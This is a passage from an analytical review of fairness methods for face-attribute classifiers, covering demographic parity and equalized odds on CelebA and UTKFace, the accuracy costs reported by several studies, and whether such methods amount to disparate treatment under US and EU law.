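Lohaus and colleagues then built a network that uses the sensitive attribute openly. It has two outputs, or heads, which read the same last layer. Head $f$ predicts the target attribute and head $g$ predicts the sensitive attribute, with training that pushes $g$ towards 0 or 1. After training, they combine the heads:

$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1\,g(x) + a_2$$

The prediction is positive when $F(x)$ is above zero. If $g$ is 0 for women and 1 for men, a woman receives a positive prediction when $f(x) > -a_2$, and a man when $f(x) > -a_1 - a_2$. The constants $a_1$ and $a_2$ therefore set a separate threshold on $f(x)$ for each group.

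For example, the previous section's illustrative thresholds for "attractive" were 0.67 for women and 0.26 for men. The output $f$ is on the log-odds scale, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, where these thresholds become 0.71 and −1.05. Setting $a_2 = -0.71$ and $a_1 = 1.76$ reproduces both. A photograph with a score of 0.5 then counts as "attractive" if $g$ classifies the person as a man and "not attractive" if it classifies the person as a woman.

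If $g$ is always right, the method is the same as using group thresholds. Each mistake gives someone the other group's threshold, but on CelebA $g$ predicts sex correctly so often that the difference in accuracy is small.

The two heads can also merge into one. Each is a weighted sum of the same last-layer numbers $z(x)$, plus a constant. Let $u$ and $c$ be the weights and the constant of head $f$, and $v$ and $d$ those of head $g$. Then

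$$F(x) = (u + a_1 v)\cdot z(x) + (c + a_1 d + a_2)$$

The merged network has the same structure as an ordinary classifier, so someone who inspected only its layout would not see that it infers sex and adjusts the score accordingly.

### Where the penalty method stalls

With "attractive" as the target and sex as the sensitive attribute, the methods were about equally accurate at any parity gap they could all reach. But the penalty method could not reduce the gap below about 10 percentage points, however large $\lambda$ was. The two-headed network and the group thresholds could bring it close to zero.

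The next table shows each method's accuracy on eight targets, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy Lohaus and colleagues reached after cutting the unconstrained model's parity gap by at least 50%, and the second is for a cut of at least 80%. A dash means that no network using that method reached the required gap.

| Target | Group thresholds | Two-headed network | Relabelling | Penalty |
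|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 79.6% / 77.2% | 80.2% / 77.0% | 79.9% / 76.7% | 80.2% / – |
| Bags under eyes | 84.5% / 83.4% | 84.2% / 83.3% | 83.4% / 81.9% | 82.7% / 82.7% |
| Bangs | 94.7% / 93.4% | 94.6% / 93.0% | 94.8% / – | – / – |
| Black hair | 89.6% / 89.6% | 89.1% / 88.8% | 90.0% / 89.9% | 90.2% / – |
| Eyeglasses | 96.8% / 96.3% | 97.8% / 96.5% | 97.2% / – | – / – |
| High cheekbones | 86.4% / 84.6% | 86.2% / 84.4% | 85.5% / – | 83.5% / – |
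| Smiling | 92.4% / 91.4% | 92.3% / 91.2% | 92.1% / – | – / – |
| Young | 87.7% / 86.2% | 87.6% / 85.9% | 86.8% / 85.7% | 87.0% / – |

The penalty achieved the 80% cut for only one target, and relabelling achieved it for four. Group thresholds do not have the highest accuracy in every row, even though they are optimal in theory. The proof of optimality assumes that the scores are true probabilities, but a trained network only estimates them. These methods also start from separately trained networks.

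The squared penalty probably stalls partly because it has little effect when the gap is small. At an average-score gap of 0.1, $R$ is only 0.01. On a smaller network, Lohaus and colleagues also tried penalizing the absolute gap, whose effect doesn't weaken as the gap shrinks. That version always reduced the gap as much as required, but sometimes by making the classifier useless. Its accuracy on smiling fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

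A different obstacle arises when the inputs contain little information about the group. Lipton and colleagues trained a classifier on about 9,000 applications to a US master's programme in computer science, after artificially marking down a quarter of the admitted women. Because the applications gave only weak clues to sex, a training method that did not use sex at prediction time could raise women's admission rate only from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's. It also newly rejected 43 applicants, five of them women. Separate thresholds for men and women could nearly equalise the two rates, with accuracy less than 1% lower than that method's.

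### Do penalized networks behave like group thresholds?

Lohaus and colleagues used the two-headed network to examine what a penalized network does. They looked for values of $a_1$ and $a_2$ that made $f + a_1 g + a_2$ give the same predictions as a network trained with the penalty. For "attractive", the predictions matched about as closely as those of two penalized networks trained from different random starting points. When they instead subtracted a multiple of $g$ and a constant from the penalized network's output, the result matched the unconstrained model's predictions about as closely as a second unconstrained model would have.

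They then measured how many predictions depended on apparent sex. In the two-headed copy of each penalized network, they replaced each person's $g$ with the median value for the other sex. This changed about 30% of predictions of "attractive" in the copies of the fairest networks, whereas retraining with a different random start changes only about 7%. With relabelling, on a smaller network, the replacement changed up to 35% of predictions.

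The evidence is much weaker for smiling, where the penalty narrowed the parity gap only from about 15 points to 10. Few predictions changed, and Lohaus and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the network treats the sexes differently. The test is also indirect, because it changes an input that the copy has and the original network lacks. Still, random variation in training cannot easily explain a difference as large as the one between 30% and 7%.

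### The argument that this is disparate treatment

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group without justification. Enforcing demographic parity is a way to reduce disparate impact, but Lohaus and colleagues argue that it can amount to disparate treatment.

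Their argument covers decisions about jobs, education and housing, so it would not apply to a camera that waits for people to smile. The clearest rule is in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which since 1991 has forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) describes a city whose written exam predicts success as a fire captain for white candidates but not for others. Weighting the exam differently by race would be illegal, even though the city had a legitimate reason to do so.

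The argument has three premises:

1. Treatment can be disparate even if the decision-maker infers the group instead of being told it. In *Hunt v. Cromartie*, the plaintiffs showed that location had served as a proxy for race. Lohaus and colleagues add that denying this for photographs would mean denying that anyone can discriminate on the basis of appearance.

2. The two-headed network treats people disparately. It gives different decisions to people with the same $f(x)$ because of their inferred sex or race. US courts accept indirect evidence of intent, such as proof that an employer systematically treated similarly situated people outside the group better.

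3. Networks trained with a penalty or on altered labels make nearly the same decisions as the two-headed network. Since the legal test looks at systematic behaviour, what is true of the two-headed network is true of them.

Lohaus and colleagues conclude that these methods are likely to be unlawful in many situations, and they call for legal reform to permit them. They think the conclusion is strongest when the unconstrained model has a large parity gap and the developer removes most of that gap. They consider many other fairness criteria less likely to involve disparate treatment.

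The third premise conflicts with the view, defended by Joshua Kroll and colleagues in 2017, that building fairness into a system's design is legally safer than adjusting its scores afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this view depends on not knowing how the trained system behaves. Once someone shows that a penalized network acts as if it had group thresholds, the timing of the developer's adjustment matters less.

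Kim raises a more basic difficulty in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), which is that no single "correct" model exists. Developers make many choices when building a model, and equally good models can give the same person different predictions, so nobody was necessarily entitled to the prediction that the unconstrained model would have made. The 7% of predictions that change on retraining support this. Lohaus and colleagues concede that they cannot identify a particular person who lost out because of sex, but maintain that the much larger share of changes in their test makes it likely that some people did.

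Their second premise also depends on whether people with the same $f(x)$ are "similarly situated". If the training labels are biased or do not measure performance directly, equal scores may hide real differences. Lohaus and colleagues accept this as a possible defence, but only in narrow circumstances. The defence would be easier to make for a label such as "attractive", which records an annotator's opinion, than for "eyeglasses".

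Legal scholars also disagree about where the legal analysis should begin. According to Kim, Bent treats any race-aware model as discriminatory on its face, then looks for a justification in affirmative action law. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) likewise expect courts to regard fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". They warn that these methods face serious risks under the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, because courts increasingly demand individual consideration and reject numerical weights for race. They see a possible solution in the case law on government contracting, which has long allowed explicit racial and gender preferences, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

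Kim thinks a court should ask whether a particular method discriminates at all before applying affirmative action law, which imposes a heavy burden of justification. In Kim's view, collecting better data or redefining the target does not discriminate, even if the developer does it with race in mind. This defence is weaker for group thresholds, which apply different cutoffs to people in different groups.

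All these articles predate the Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, which challenged race-based affirmative action in college admissions. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) note in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that the ruling may affect affirmative action more generally, because it includes broad statements about how to interpret the Fourteenth Amendment.

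### Quotas and corrections in EU law

Lohaus and colleagues say EU law gives more room to correct indirect discrimination, which is roughly equivalent to disparate impact. Weerts and colleagues show that how much room there is depends on how a court classifies the correction. EU law permits "positive action" to help disadvantaged groups, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has been strict about quotas. It rejected a policy in *Kalanke* (1995) that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man, but accepted a similar policy in *Marschall* (1997) because reasons specific to an individual man could still tip the decision in his favour.

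Weerts and colleagues argue that when base rates differ, any method that enforces demographic parity creates "hidden" quotas, whether or not it uses explicit thresholds. They doubt that such methods would be upheld as positive action. A tie-breaker might be upheld if it treated candidates as equally qualified when their scores differed by no more than, say, 0.05, and if someone reviewed each case individually. The illustrative thresholds of 0.67 and 0.26 for "attractive" differ by 0.41, far more than 0.05.

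But a correction may count as avoiding discrimination, which the law requires. In that case, the strict limits on positive action do not apply. The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute said that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had to act, because its algorithm must not make matches less accurate for those users.

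Weerts and colleagues would apply the same reasoning to corrections for biased labels, but they do not think demographic parity is a good way to make those corrections. Equalizing the rates assumes that label bias explains the whole difference in base rates, and it does not identify which people have the wrong label. If part of the difference is real, the method can overcorrect and become positive action. They prefer choosing a better target variable or modeling how the labels came to be wrong.

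## The measured accuracy cost on CelebA and UTKFace

Researchers train networks with and without a fairness requirement and compare their accuracy, because theory alone does not determine how much demographic parity reduces accuracy on a real dataset.

The Fair Fairness Benchmark is the largest such comparison that includes faces. Han and colleagues built it because earlier papers prepared their data so differently that their results weren't comparable. On one census dataset, the accuracies in five papers differed by up to 17 percentage points.

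The benchmark covers 45,079 training runs on 14 main tasks, plus one task on online comments. Three of the 14 tasks use faces from CelebA and one uses faces from UTKFace. The networks receive images of only 48 by 48 pixels. Han and colleagues split the images at random, so photographs of the same celebrity can appear in both the training and the test set, which CelebA's original split prevents.

### Where the unconstrained networks start

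With sex as the sensitive attribute, the unconstrained networks had these averages over ten runs:

| Target attribute | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Base-rate gap | Known-label ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive (CelebA) | 78.2% | 52.4 points | 40 points | 83% |
| Wavy hair (CelebA) | 82.5% | 33.9 points | 31 points | 87% |
| Age (UTKFace) | 83.3% | 25.7 points | about 18 points | 91% |
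| Smiling (CelebA) | 90.0% | 14.1 points | 14 points | 94% |

Han and colleagues report the accuracies and parity gaps. They do not list base rates by sex, but these can be calculated from the benchmark's averages for the share of positive labels, the ratio of the two sexes' positive prediction rates, and the gaps in true and false positive rates. For "attractive", the calculation gives a 40-point difference in base rates between the sexes, which matches a direct count of the labels.

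The difference between the sexes is larger in the networks' predictions than in the labels, by about 12 points on "attractive" and about 8 points on UTKFace. On smiling, the difference is almost the same in both.

All four accuracies are below the known-label ceiling, so the labels alone don't force lower accuracy on any of these tasks. If accuracy falls, either the network's predictions from the photographs are uncertain or the fairness method works badly.

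### Fairness varies more than accuracy between runs

Han and colleagues ran most methods at 10 to 15 strengths each, with the same data preparation and stopping rule. The HSIC penalty had the best trade-off overall, while adversarial training was erratic. However, the HSIC penalty did relatively worse on images than on tabular data, in both accuracy and fairness. Network size had no clear relationship with accuracy or fairness across nine architectures with 11.6 to 126.9 million parameters.

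During training, fairness scores varied more between runs than accuracy did. The unconstrained results show the same pattern for "attractive", with a standard deviation of 0.4 points for accuracy and 1.3 for the parity gap, and for UTKFace, with 0.7 and 1.9. "Smiling" is an exception, with 3.4 for accuracy and 1.1 for the gap, which suggests that one or two of the ten runs went badly and lowered the 90.0% average.

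Small batches may be one cause of unstable fairness. A network trains on one small batch of photographs at a time, and a fairness penalty relies on an estimate of the gap between groups from that batch alone. The benchmark used batches of 128, in which about 29 faces belong to the older group by CelebA's "Young" label, so the estimate is noisy.

In *FairNVT*, Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this with a newer method. They reduced the batch size from 256 to 64 while predicting "big nose" with age as the sensitive attribute. Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.5%, and the parity gap narrowed from 22.9 to 14.8 points. The same change made little difference when they predicted smiling with sex as the sensitive attribute, where the groups are closer in size.

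### Why pooled curves hide the cost of a single task

To show many datasets in one plot, Han and colleagues divide each network's accuracy and parity gap by those of the unconstrained network on the same task. The unconstrained network is therefore at (1, 1) for every task. The plot shows which methods tend to do better, but not how much accuracy a network loses on any one task when parity is enforced.

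One reason is that equal distances on the plot represent different numbers of points. Halving the gap removes 26 points for "attractive" but only 7 for smiling.

The tasks also differ in their baseline accuracy, the accuracy of a classifier that gives every image the same answer. Always answering "no" for wavy hair is right for 68% of the images, or 82% of the unconstrained accuracy. Always answering "yes" for "attractive" is right for 51%, or 66% of the unconstrained accuracy. A relative accuracy of 0.82 could therefore come from a wavy-hair classifier that always answers "no" or from a network that still predicts 64% of the "attractive" labels correctly.

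### "Attractive" near parity

Han and colleagues plot a separate trade-off for "attractive", but their tables give only the unconstrained results. Figures near parity come from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, who started from almost the same point, with an accuracy of 78.1% and a parity gap of 51.7 points between the sexes. They compared five penalties, including a new one of their own based on the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. All figures are averages over ten runs:

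| Penalty on | Accuracy, groups by sex | Parity gap left, by sex | Accuracy, groups by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unconstrained) | 78.1% | 51.7 points | 78.1% |
| Gap in average scores | 62.4% | 0.5 points | 66.8% |
| Difference between the groups' representations | 62.5% | 1.4 points | 65.8% |
| HSIC | 63.4% | 2.2 points | 66.0% |
| Mutual information between prediction and group | 65.5% | 4.0 points | 63.0% |
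| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | 65.1% | 1.0 points | 65.3% |

Reaching near-parity between the sexes lowered these networks' accuracy by 12.6 to 15.7 points. Liu, Chen and colleagues' own penalty lowered accuracy by 13.1 points on CelebA, although they say in their main text that it lowers accuracy by less than 3.1%, with one exception, on criminal-justice records.

These losses are much larger than parity requires, as a crude alternative shows. In Han and colleagues' results, the unconstrained network predicts "attractive" for about 75% of women and 23% of men, and about 83% of its negative predictions for men are correct. Suppose a developer picked men with negative predictions at random and changed them to positive until men also reached 75%. This would change the predictions for 52% of men. Each change would lose 0.66 correct predictions on average (0.83 minus 0.17), and men make up about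 42% of the images, so accuracy would fall by

$$0.52 \times 0.66 \times 0.42 \approx 0.145$$

or 14.5 points, to about 64%. Three of the five penalties did slightly worse than this and two did slightly better.

The results by age are weaker still. The unconstrained gap between younger and older people is 41.7 points, and the older group makes up about 23% of the images. A developer could close the gap by changing 41.7% of the older group's predictions, which is 9.6% of all predictions. Even if every change made a correct prediction wrong, accuracy would be 68.5%, which is higher than the final accuracy with any of the five penalties.

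Both alternatives require information about each person's group, which the penalized networks do not receive. This matters more for age than for sex. Tang and colleagues trained part of their network to recognize the sensitive attribute, and it identified sex with 99% accuracy but the "Young" label with only 88%.

Unstable training is a likely reason for the penalties' poor results. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was typically 3 to 5 points with a penalty, compared with 0.5 points without one. Liu, Chen and colleagues report only one tuned setting per penalty for CelebA, so a weaker setting might have kept far more accuracy at a slightly larger gap.

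Older results support this reading. In 2022, Lohaus and colleagues used separate thresholds for men and women to close at least 80% of the gap between the sexes on "attractive", and accuracy was still 77.2%. If their unconstrained gap was also about 50 points, at most 10 points remained. Reaching exact parity by changing predictions for men would then lower accuracy by at most 4.2 points, to no less than 73%. Their unconstrained networks were probably about two points more accurate than Liu, Chen and colleagues', which is too little to explain a difference of 8 points or more.

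### FairNVT: a small cost on smiling

The benchmark's networks are modest by current standards. FairNVT, which Tang and colleagues published in April 2026, builds on a vision transformer (a type of image network) already trained on a large collection of general photographs. The transformer stays fixed while one set of small added modules learns the target attribute and another learns the sensitive attribute. FairNVT adds random noise to the output of the second set and penalizes the gap in average scores.

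On smiling, with sex as the sensitive attribute, Tang and colleagues varied the weight of that penalty, with one run for each setting:

| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 14.5 points |
| 0.01 | 93.0% | 14.3 points |
| 0.3 | 93.1% | 9.1 points |
| 1.0 | 92.1% | 5.7 points |

Narrowing the gap to 9.1 points barely reduced accuracy, and narrowing it to 5.7 points reduced accuracy by 1.1 points. This fits the theory that the first reductions in the gap lower accuracy the least. The fairest of these networks was more accurate than Han and colleagues' unconstrained average of 90.0%, so on this task a better starting network affected accuracy more than the fairness requirement did.

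Another set of single runs compared the full FairNVT method with the same network using only the penalty. With no fairness parts, the network was 93.1% accurate with a gap of 14.1 points. Adding only the penalty reduced the gap to 8.6 points but lowered accuracy to 92.7%. The full method was 93.1% accurate with a gap of 9.1 points. FairNVT's new parts therefore recovered about 0.4 points of accuracy at nearly the same gap, but this difference could be chance, since the full method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over three runs.

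Tang and colleagues' main comparison makes the improvement look larger because it uses an ordinary transformer, "Vanilla", which is 89.6% accurate on smiling with a gap of 16.4 points. FairNVT is fairer than Vanilla and 3.5 points more accurate, but the version of FairNVT without any fairness parts is also 3.5 points more accurate. The gain in accuracy therefore most likely comes from the network's design and tuning.

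Tang and colleagues also plotted trade-off curves for four tasks. FairNVT had the best curves for predicting smiling and wavy hair, with sex as the sensitive attribute. It did about as well as the other methods on the two tasks with age as the sensitive attribute, which were predicting "big nose" and predicting sex on UTKFace. The UTKFace task swaps the benchmark's target and sensitive attribute.

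In Tang and colleagues' table, FairNVT was 87.8% accurate on wavy hair with a parity gap of 30.4 points, while a competing network called FairNet was 82.5% accurate with nearly the same gap, 30.2 points. Neither network is close to parity. The base-rate gap for wavy hair is about 31 points, so a classifier without any errors would have about the same parity gap.

The tuning was also unequal. FairNVT has more settings to adjust, and its listed values allow 3,456 combinations before counting learning rates, compared with 3 to 16 for each of the four rival fairness methods. Tang and colleagues probably did not try all 3,456, since one run takes about three hours, but they still had many more chances to find a good setting for FairNVT. They also had to write their own version of one rival, FairVPT, because its developers had not released the code.

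A small drop in accuracy can be misleading. For "big nose," FairNVT reduced the gap between the sexes from Vanilla's 33.1 points to 8.1, while accuracy fell only from 81.6% to 81.2%. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on people with and without the label, was just 67.4%, and a classifier that always answers "no" would score 50%. When a network recognizes an attribute this poorly, many of its predictions are uncertain, and changing them lowers accuracy only slightly.

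### A trade-off that developers can adjust after training

A developer who uses a penalty has to train a new network to get a smaller gap. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, June 2026) presents a method that doesn't require retraining. It builds on the group thresholds of Zeng and colleagues, but training also shapes the scores so that accuracy recovers quickly once the developer permits a small gap.

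Sakata and Fukuchi tested the method on predicting the "attractive" label in CelebA and whether a person is 30 or older in UTKFace, with sex as the sensitive attribute in both. On CelebA, training one network took about 50 minutes, and finding the thresholds for ten gaps then took 0.05 seconds. FairBiNN, a competing method, requires training a new network for each gap, so ten gaps would take more than six hours.

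They score each method by hypervolume, the area that its trade-off curve covers on a plot of accuracy against the parity gap. Larger is better:

| Method | "Attractive", CelebA | Age 30 or over, UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| Sakata and Fukuchi's method | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| EPO (retrains for each gap) | 0.773 | 0.846 |
| Group thresholds on an ordinary network | 0.726 | 0.820 |
| FairBiNN (retrains for each gap) | 0.692 | 0.888 |
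| YOTO (one network, adjustable) | 0.607 | 0.748 |

The new method has the highest score on CelebA, while FairBiNN has the highest on UTKFace. The new method does better on both datasets on a second measure, where a lower score means fewer poor combinations of accuracy and fairness. On CelebA, however, its average lead over YOTO on this second measure comes from a minority of the five runs, and YOTO did slightly better in the median run.

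These areas cannot be converted into percentage points of accuracy. Sakata and Fukuchi rescale both axes to the range of all the methods' results and measure the area from a point beyond the worst result. A perfect score would be at least 1.23, so a score of 0.820 cannot be read as 82%. The new method scores better than ordinary group thresholds, but the scores don't measure how many more points of accuracy it preserves at a given gap.

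The tuning favoured the new method over two of its rivals, EPO and YOTO. For their own method and for ordinary group thresholds, Sakata and Fukuchi chose the version of the network with the largest hypervolume on a separate set of images. For EPO and YOTO, they chose the version with the lowest training-style loss. EPO and YOTO were therefore judged on a measure they had not been tuned for, so the comparison with ordinary group thresholds is the most reliable.

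FairNVT's tests do not include "attractive", the task with the largest measured accuracy loss. Among the results these studies report as numbers, the highest accuracy near parity on that task is still the 77.2% from 2022.

### Does a larger base-rate gap mean a larger loss?

One study's results for "attractive" and smiling suggest that narrowing the parity gap lowers accuracy more when the base-rate gap is larger. With Lohaus and colleagues' group thresholds, going from a 50% cut in the parity gap to an 80% cut lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on "attractive", which has a base-rate gap of 40 points, and by 1.0 point on smiling, which has a base-rate gap of 14 points.

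Eyeglasses are an exception to this pattern. FairNVT predicts them with 99.6% accuracy and has a parity gap of 11.2 points between the sexes. A classifier with so few errors must have nearly the same gap as the labels, so the base-rate gap is at least 10 points. The known-label ceiling on accuracy under exact parity is then at most 95.7%, so exact parity would lower FairNVT's accuracy by about 4 points or more.

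Lohaus and colleagues' results for eyeglasses agree with this calculation. If the base-rate gap is about 11 points and a fifth of it may remain, the ceiling is about 96.3%, which is the accuracy their group thresholds reached after an 80% cut. An ordinary network reaches about 99%, so the loss is nearly 3 points. The loss on smiling is probably between 1 and 2 points, even though its base-rate gap is larger, because many faces are on the border between smiling and not smiling, while almost every prediction about eyeglasses is certain.

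The same applies to predicting sex on UTKFace with age as the sensitive attribute. FairNVT is 97.7% accurate on this task, with a parity gap of 18.2 points. Its true and false positive rates are nearly equal across the age groups, so most of the gap must come from the labels. The smaller group makes up 36% of the images, so a classifier that satisfies parity can be at most about 93.5% accurate. Parity would therefore lower accuracy by about 4 points, whatever fairness method is used.

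Group sizes also affect the accuracy loss. On "attractive", the base-rate gap between younger and older people is about 46 points, larger than the gap between the sexes. But the older group is small, so the ceiling is about 90% by age, compared with 83% by sex. Four of the five penalties also reduced accuracy less when applied by age than by sex.

The base-rate gap alone therefore poorly predicts the loss on these tasks. Better classifiers will not necessarily lose less accuracy under parity, because as accuracy approaches 100%, the loss approaches the minimum that the labels impose.

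The following table gives the losses for each task. "Measured" rows come from trained networks, and "Calculated" rows are limits on the loss at exact parity. The upper limits assume that a developer who knows each person's sex changes predictions at random within one group, while the lower limits follow from the labels. The 2022 losses are relative to accuracy with half the gap already closed, so the full loss is probably larger.

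| Task (sensitive attribute) | Basis | Unconstrained accuracy | Accuracy near parity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive (sex) | Measured, five penalties, 2025 | 78.1% | 62.4–65.5%, gap 0.5–4.0 points | 12.6–15.7 points |
| Attractive (sex) | Measured, group thresholds, 2022 | 79.6% with half the gap closed | 77.2%, at least 80% of the gap closed | 2.4 points or more |
| Attractive (age) | Measured, five penalties, 2025 | 78.1% | 63.0–66.8% | 11.4–15.2 points |
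| Smiling (sex) | Measured, FairNVT, 2026 | 93.2% | 92.1%, gap 5.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Smiling (sex) | Measured, group thresholds, 2022 | 92.4% with half the gap closed | 91.4%, at least 80% of the gap closed | 1.0 point or more |
| Wavy hair (sex) | Calculated upper limit | 82.5% | at least 71% | at most 11 points |
| Age, UTKFace (sex) | Calculated upper limit | 83.3% | at least 75% | at most about 8 points |
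| Eyeglasses (sex) | Calculated lower limit | 99.6% | at most 95.7% | at least about 4 points |
| Sex, UTKFace (age) | Calculated lower limit | 97.7% | at most about 93.5% | at least about 4 points |

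## Equal error rates as the criterion, and what happens to each group's accuracy

Demographic parity can force a classifier to make mistakes when base rates differ. Equalized odds compares only the groups' true positive and false positive rates, so a classifier that makes no mistakes satisfies it even when base rates differ.

### Why an accurate classifier cannot meet both criteria

Let $b$ be a group's base rate, $t$ its true positive rate and $f$ its false positive rate. The group's rate of positive predictions is

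$$r = b\,t + (1-b)\,f$$

A perfect classifier has a true positive rate of $t = 1$ and a false positive rate of $f = 0$ in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds. But its rate of positive predictions in each group equals that group's base rate ($r = b$), so groups with different base rates still have a parity gap. For "attractive" on CelebA, with sex as the sensitive attribute, this gap is 40 percentage points.

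Any classifier that satisfies equalized odds has the same $t$ and the same $f$ in both groups. Subtracting the men's rate of positive predictions from the women's gives

$$r_w - r_m = (b_w - b_m)(t - f)$$

The difference $t - f$ measures how well the classifier separates people with the trait from people without it. The better it separates them, the larger the remaining parity gap. With $t$ at 80% and $f$ at 20%, the gap for "attractive" is 24 points.

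Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, prove what happens when a developer insists on both criteria. If base rates differ, the best classifier that meets both exactly is no more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer. The proof takes three steps:

1. Parity makes the left side of the last equation zero. The base rates differ, so $t - f$ must be zero.

2. With $t = f$, people with and without the trait are equally likely to receive a positive prediction. If $b$ now stands for the base rate of the whole population, accuracy is

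$$b\,t + (1-b)(1-t) = (1-b) + (2b-1)\,t$$

3. This is a straight line in $t$, so its highest point is at one end. At $t = 1$ the accuracy is $b$, the score for always answering "yes". At $t = 0$ it is $1-b$, the score for always answering "no".

About 51% of CelebA images have the label "attractive", so 51% is the best possible accuracy under both equalized odds and demographic parity. Relaxing one of these criteria slightly hardly helps. If equalized odds still holds exactly but a parity gap of 5 points is allowed, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most 12.5 points, and accuracy can reach only about 56%.

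### "Attractive" under each criterion

Chai and colleagues also tested the two criteria separately on the "attractive" label, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They froze a trained ResNet-50, reduced its representation of each photograph to two numbers, and retrained only the final step, which weighs those numbers and adds a separate constant for each sex. The constants work like group thresholds, so the method needs each person's sex at prediction time.

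The next table gives averages over three runs. The equalized odds gap is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 82.7% | 26.4 points |
| Random changes to predictions, by group (FACT) | 80.9% | 12.3 points |
| Group thresholds (G-STAR) | 80.8% | 5.5 points |
| Selective retraining of the last layer (SELF) | 81.7% | 4.1 points |
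| Chai and colleagues' method | 81.5% | 3.0 points |

The method removed almost nine-tenths of the gap and reduced accuracy by 1.1 points. The standard deviations for accuracy are between 0.6 and 1.3 points, so the table is weak evidence of which fairness method is the most accurate. When the target was demographic parity instead, the parity gap fell from 18.6 to 2.9 points and accuracy fell to 81.2%.

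Closing the last few points of the equalized odds gap may reduce accuracy more than closing the first 23. Chai and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 79.7% at a gap of zero, a loss of 2.9 points, which they treat as an upper limit. The estimate assumes that the scores for each combination of sex and label follow bell curves of the same width.

They also calculated a limit on the accuracy of any fairness method applied to the same kind of network. They searched for the true positive and true negative rates for each sex that would give the highest overall accuracy. Overall accuracy could not exceed the unconstrained model's, and neither sex's accuracy could exceed the best that ordinary training achieved for that sex. On CelebA, the limit barely changes as the permitted equalized odds gap shrinks, but it falls noticeably as the permitted parity gap shrinks.

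The flat line is weak evidence that equalized odds preserves accuracy in practice. Suppose the unconstrained model is 82% accurate for both sexes. A true positive rate of 82% and a false positive rate of 18% for everyone would satisfy equalized odds with no loss of accuracy. The calculation allows any such combination, whether or not a network could achieve those rates from the photographs. The limit therefore shows that equalized odds does not conflict with the base rates, but the trained networks are better evidence of how much accuracy is lost in practice.

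### Can the parity result be compared with earlier ones?

An accuracy of 81.2% with a parity gap of 2.9 points appears far better than anything in the previous section, where the best accuracy near parity was 77.2%. But the starting gap was also much smaller, at 18.6 points, compared with the 52.4 points that the Fair Fairness Benchmark reports for the same target and sensitive attribute. How the gap is defined does not explain this difference, because Chai and colleagues use the ordinary demographic parity gap.

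The final figures are hard to reconcile with CelebA's base rates. False negatives among women and false positives among men narrow the parity gap, while the opposite mistakes widen it. To reduce a base-rate gap of 40 points to a parity gap of 2.9, the narrowing mistakes must exceed the widening ones by 37 points. This total adds the difference among women, as a percentage of all women, to the difference among men, as a percentage of all men.

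An accuracy of 81.2% means that 18.8% of all predictions are wrong. The error rates for men and women can then add up to at most 45 percentage points, and only if every mistake is about men, who make up 41.9% of the images. That leaves at most 4 points for mistakes that widen the gap between the sexes, so the network would have to wrongly call almost no women "attractive" and miss almost no men with the label. The benchmark's unconstrained network made the second mistake on about 13% of all men.

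A network classifying photographs is unlikely to make such selective mistakes, so the code or the data preparation probably differs from the paper's description. Chai and colleagues' starting equalized odds gap of 26.4 points also looks low, since the gaps in true and false positive rates add up to roughly 70 points in the benchmark's network. Their figures are useful for ranking the methods they tested, but the loss of 1.5 points is not comparable with the losses of 12.6 to 15.7 points in other networks near parity.

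### Equal error rates with little loss: SHaSaM

Contrastive learning provides better evidence that enforcing equalized odds on "attractive" reduces accuracy only slightly. This method trains a network to place photographs with the same label close together in its representation and photographs with different labels far apart. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, showed that when sex and the label are correlated, the network can also reduce its loss by learning to recognise sex. Their remedy, FSCL, pushes each photograph away only from photographs of people of the same sex with a different label, so sex no longer helps the network tell them apart.

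*SHASAM* (Majee and Iyer, 2026) adds a way of choosing the photographs. For each set of faces, it selects people of the other sex with the same label whom the network places far away, and people of the same sex with a different label whom it places close by. These comparisons are the hardest for the network. Each training step uses equal numbers of both kinds, so the larger groups do not dominate.

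The table shows their results for "attractive", averaged over three runs with a small ResNet-18 network. The equalized odds gaps may be calculated differently from Chai and colleagues' sum.

| Training | Accuracy, groups by sex | Equalized odds gap, by sex | Accuracy, groups by age | Equalized odds gap, by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.6% | 27.8 points | 79.8% | 16.8 points |
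| Ordinary contrastive loss | 80.5% | 30.5 points | 80.1% | 21.7 points |
| Ordinary contrastive loss, hard examples | 81.5% | 24.6 points | 81.0% | 14.3 points |
| FSCL | 79.1% | 6.5 points | 79.1% | 12.4 points |
| SHaSaM | 81.3% | 5.5 points | 79.6% | 9.9 points |

SHaSaM is 1.7 points more accurate than the ordinary network, and its gap between the sexes is a fifth as large. Most of the accuracy gain comes from contrastive training and hard examples. The model in the third row uses both but not the fairness loss, and SHaSaM is less accurate than that model by 0.2 points when groups are split by sex and 1.4 points when they are split by age.

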